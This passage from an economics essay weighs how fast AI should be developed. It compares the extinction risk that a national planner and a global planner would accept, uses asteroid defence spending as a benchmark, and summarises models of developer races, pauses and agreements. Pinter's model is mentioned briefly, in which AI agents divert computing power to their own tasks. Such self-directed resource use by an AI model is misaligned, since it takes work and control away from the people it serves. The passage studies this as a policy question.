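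Economic growth alone could be enough to produce this result. In Jones's model with γ at 2, starting to grow at 10% instead of 2% a year sooner is worth about eight months of consumption, or $26,000 per American. (Discounting future years of life as the model does would raise the $12,500 to about $17,000, which is still lower.)

The calculation changes if AI could restore old people to youth, because everyone who died during a delay would then lose the same number of years of life. The table below applies the rule for waiting from Bostrom's undiscounted model, using INED's regional death rates. It assumes a 20% extinction risk today and a 1,400-year life for everyone after a successful launch.

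| | People who die each year | Fall in risk that makes a year's wait worthwhile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1.14% | 0.84 |
| Northern America | 0.89% | 0.64 |
| World | 0.77% | 0.54 |
| Africa | 0.75% | 0.53 |
| Asia | 0.72% | 0.50 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 0.68% | 0.47 |

On these figures, North Americans considering only their own life expectancy would stop waiting once another year removed less than 0.64 points of risk. The planner would wait until another year removed less than 0.54 points. The planner is more patient because the world's population is younger than North America's, so a smaller share of it dies during each year of delay. If the treatments worked less well or reached fewer people abroad, the planner would be even more patient.

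The planner wants a faster pace than the developer country in a narrower set of cases. This happens only if AI prevents many early deaths abroad soon after launch, the developer country gains little from speed itself, and the extra speed adds very little risk.

### What governments spend on asteroid defence

Spending on other worldwide dangers gives some idea of how governments treat risks they share with other countries. Chevalier considers asteroids in her 2025 discussion of Jones's paper on safety spending. An asteroid, like AI, could kill everyone, and a country that pays for protection also protects people who paid nothing.

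In 2005, the US Congress told NASA to find most of the larger asteroids that pass near the Earth, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflecting them began in 2015 with the DART mission, which changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. Chevalier puts the total cost at $3 billion, a deliberately generous figure. She estimates that the yearly chance of an asteroid devastating the United States was about 2.4 in a million and guesses that the programme halved it. Over ten years, this lowers the chance by 12 in a million. For 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 expected lives at around $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million per life, ten times as much.

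The figure is rough, and Chevalier mentions several adjustments that would raise it, such as the continuing cost of watching for asteroids. Her estimate also treats asteroids large enough to destroy a city as if they would kill everyone in the country. Leaving out those smaller asteroids raises the cost per American life to about $1.2 million, still far below the benchmark.

Counting foreigners has a much larger effect in the other direction. If an asteroid that could end civilization would kill all 8.2 billion people on Earth, the programme saved about 59,000 expected lives at roughly $50,000 each. According to Chevalier, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. A global planner who valued every life at even a small fraction of the American figure would have spent far more.

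Chevalier offers several explanations. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Governments may also hope someone else will pay. Lack of public interest seems a poor explanation, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

The same incentive applies to spending on AI safety. By the earlier calculation, spending 1% of American GDP on it for ten years is worthwhile for Americans alone if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.086 percentage points. A planner who valued each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at $10 million, the American figure, would approve the same spending for a reduction of about 0.004 points. A country that ignores foreigners could therefore reject safety work whose benefit to the world is more than 20 times its cost.

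Unlike AI, an asteroid makes nobody any money, so governments have no reason to want one. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because if the United States restrained its AI industry, other countries could take more risk and undo some of the benefit, especially countries whose people would gain most from higher incomes. She writes that, as of September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

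### Competition between developers

Competition gives countries and companies another reason to go faster than a planner would want. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the racing companies take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule slowed them all to the pace that is best for the three of them together, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

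Each company counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates, which explains part of the difference, but the prize for winning matters more in this case. Gan measures danger as a total that builds up over time and reaches 1.39 in a race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would remove 0.083 of that total. Without a prize, a company would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, even while ignoring the danger to the other two, so it refuses because of the prize.

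These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan makes the prize just attractive enough that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard.

Gan's common rule serves the companies' interests and leaves out benefits to the public, so a planner who counted lives saved by medicine might prefer somewhat less than 69 months. But the health benefits lost by waiting are small compared with the reduction in risk. About 3.3% of the world's people would die during the extra 51 months. Even if successful AI would have given each of them 1,400 years of life, the slower pace would be worthwhile if it lowered extinction risk by more than about three percentage points. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe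 falls by 71 points.

Competition between countries could have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their industries if they think other countries are not doing the same. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In a laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The stakes in a game are far lower than those a government faces, but the result suggests that the weaker competitor may be less careful.

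### Whether a larger danger would stop a race

Economists disagree about whether self-interested competitors would slow down if the danger were great enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that they would not. Suppose a rival is about to launch an AI with a 20% chance of killing everyone. A country faces the same risk whether it launches first or waits, but it can win the prize only by launching first. Launching first is therefore better however terrible the catastrophe would be. A planner who controlled both countries could tell both to wait.

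Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different conclusion because competitors in their model can lower the danger by pausing. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading company is ahead of safety research, so it falls if the leader stops and lets safety catch up. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, continual racing is not stable, because each company would do better by holding back. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

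*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. In the model, which has not been peer reviewed, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A moratorium can serve both countries' own interests if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning. When the countries are evenly matched and fear losing control less, both race.

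In a simplified version with our own numbers, each country has an even chance of eventually winning safely if both pause. If only one races, it wins unless its AI causes a catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and each AI separately carries the 15% risk. If a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as a safe win would be good, a country does best to pause when its rival pauses. Above 2.8 times, it does best to pause even when its rival races.

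Suppose a catastrophe would take 40 years of life from each resident. If a safe win is worth ten years per resident, the loss is four times the gain, and the country pauses. But if profit and power raise the value of winning to 20 years, the loss is only twice the gain. Both countries then race, although both would be better off if neither did. Under the same assumptions as in the third row of the first table, the prize has again made a cautious country reckless.

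An agreement could in principle prevent this. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that holds back alone is exposed to the other's progress, but both gain if both hold back. An agreement lasts only while each country would still have time to respond after discovering that the other had secretly advanced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests making developers legally liable for the danger they create, or requiring the winner to share the prize. Sharing would also help deliver treatments abroad, so it could lower the developer country's cutoff and raise everyone else's.

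So far, companies have made only voluntary promises. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan points out that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Bostrom warns that campaigns for a pause could backfire, because they could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify their rivalry.

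Private developers could also invest too little from society's point of view, even when they ignore a shared danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to their own tasks, which raises the chance of a loss that affects everyone. Investors ignore their own contribution to that chance, so in an economy with one industry they may build too much AI. In an example with two industries, more AI in one makes the other's product scarcer and more valuable. AI agents in the other industry then do more useful work, and total diversion falls, so society would be better off with more AI than investors choose to build. The example does not involve medicine or extinction.

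### What writers concerned with poorer countries ask for

According to the argument for speed, faster AI development would be good for people in poorer countries, but some researchers who write about those countries have reached a different view. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) mainly argues that these countries should take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. Three of its five authors have worked with the ILINA Program, whose research interests include AI safety.

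Abungu and colleagues expect rich countries and China to capture most of the economic gains because they have the leading developers, better infrastructure and more trained staff. Many poorer countries have grown by exporting goods and services that depend on cheap labour. If AI could do that work, companies might move it back to rich countries, and poorer countries would lose income they need for health and education. Abungu and colleagues also warn that AI could make armed conflicts more destructive, help authoritarian governments stay in power, and expose people to manipulation. They list human extinction as a possible outcome if developers can't make advanced systems act on good values.

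Such losses would greatly lower the risk the planner would accept. In the example with 7 billion people outside the developer country, suppose AI worked as intended but war and lost income left those people with 38 years of life instead of 40. The developer country would still accept a 20% risk for its ten extra years. The planner would accept none, because even successful AI would reduce the world's total years of life.

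Abungu and colleagues call on everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever influence they have over how companies build advanced AI, but they do not ask for the fastest possible development. Okumu similarly advises proceeding carefully with AI in African health care. Neither source shows what most people in poorer countries want, and some may well prefer to take more risk. Chevalier's expectation that countries with more to gain from growth might resist restraints on AI supports this. But those who favor more risk and those who favor caution could disagree more about facts than about values. People have reason to want AI sooner if they expect it to bring cures and higher incomes to poor countries, and later if they expect the benefits to stay in rich countries and the dangers to spread everywhere.
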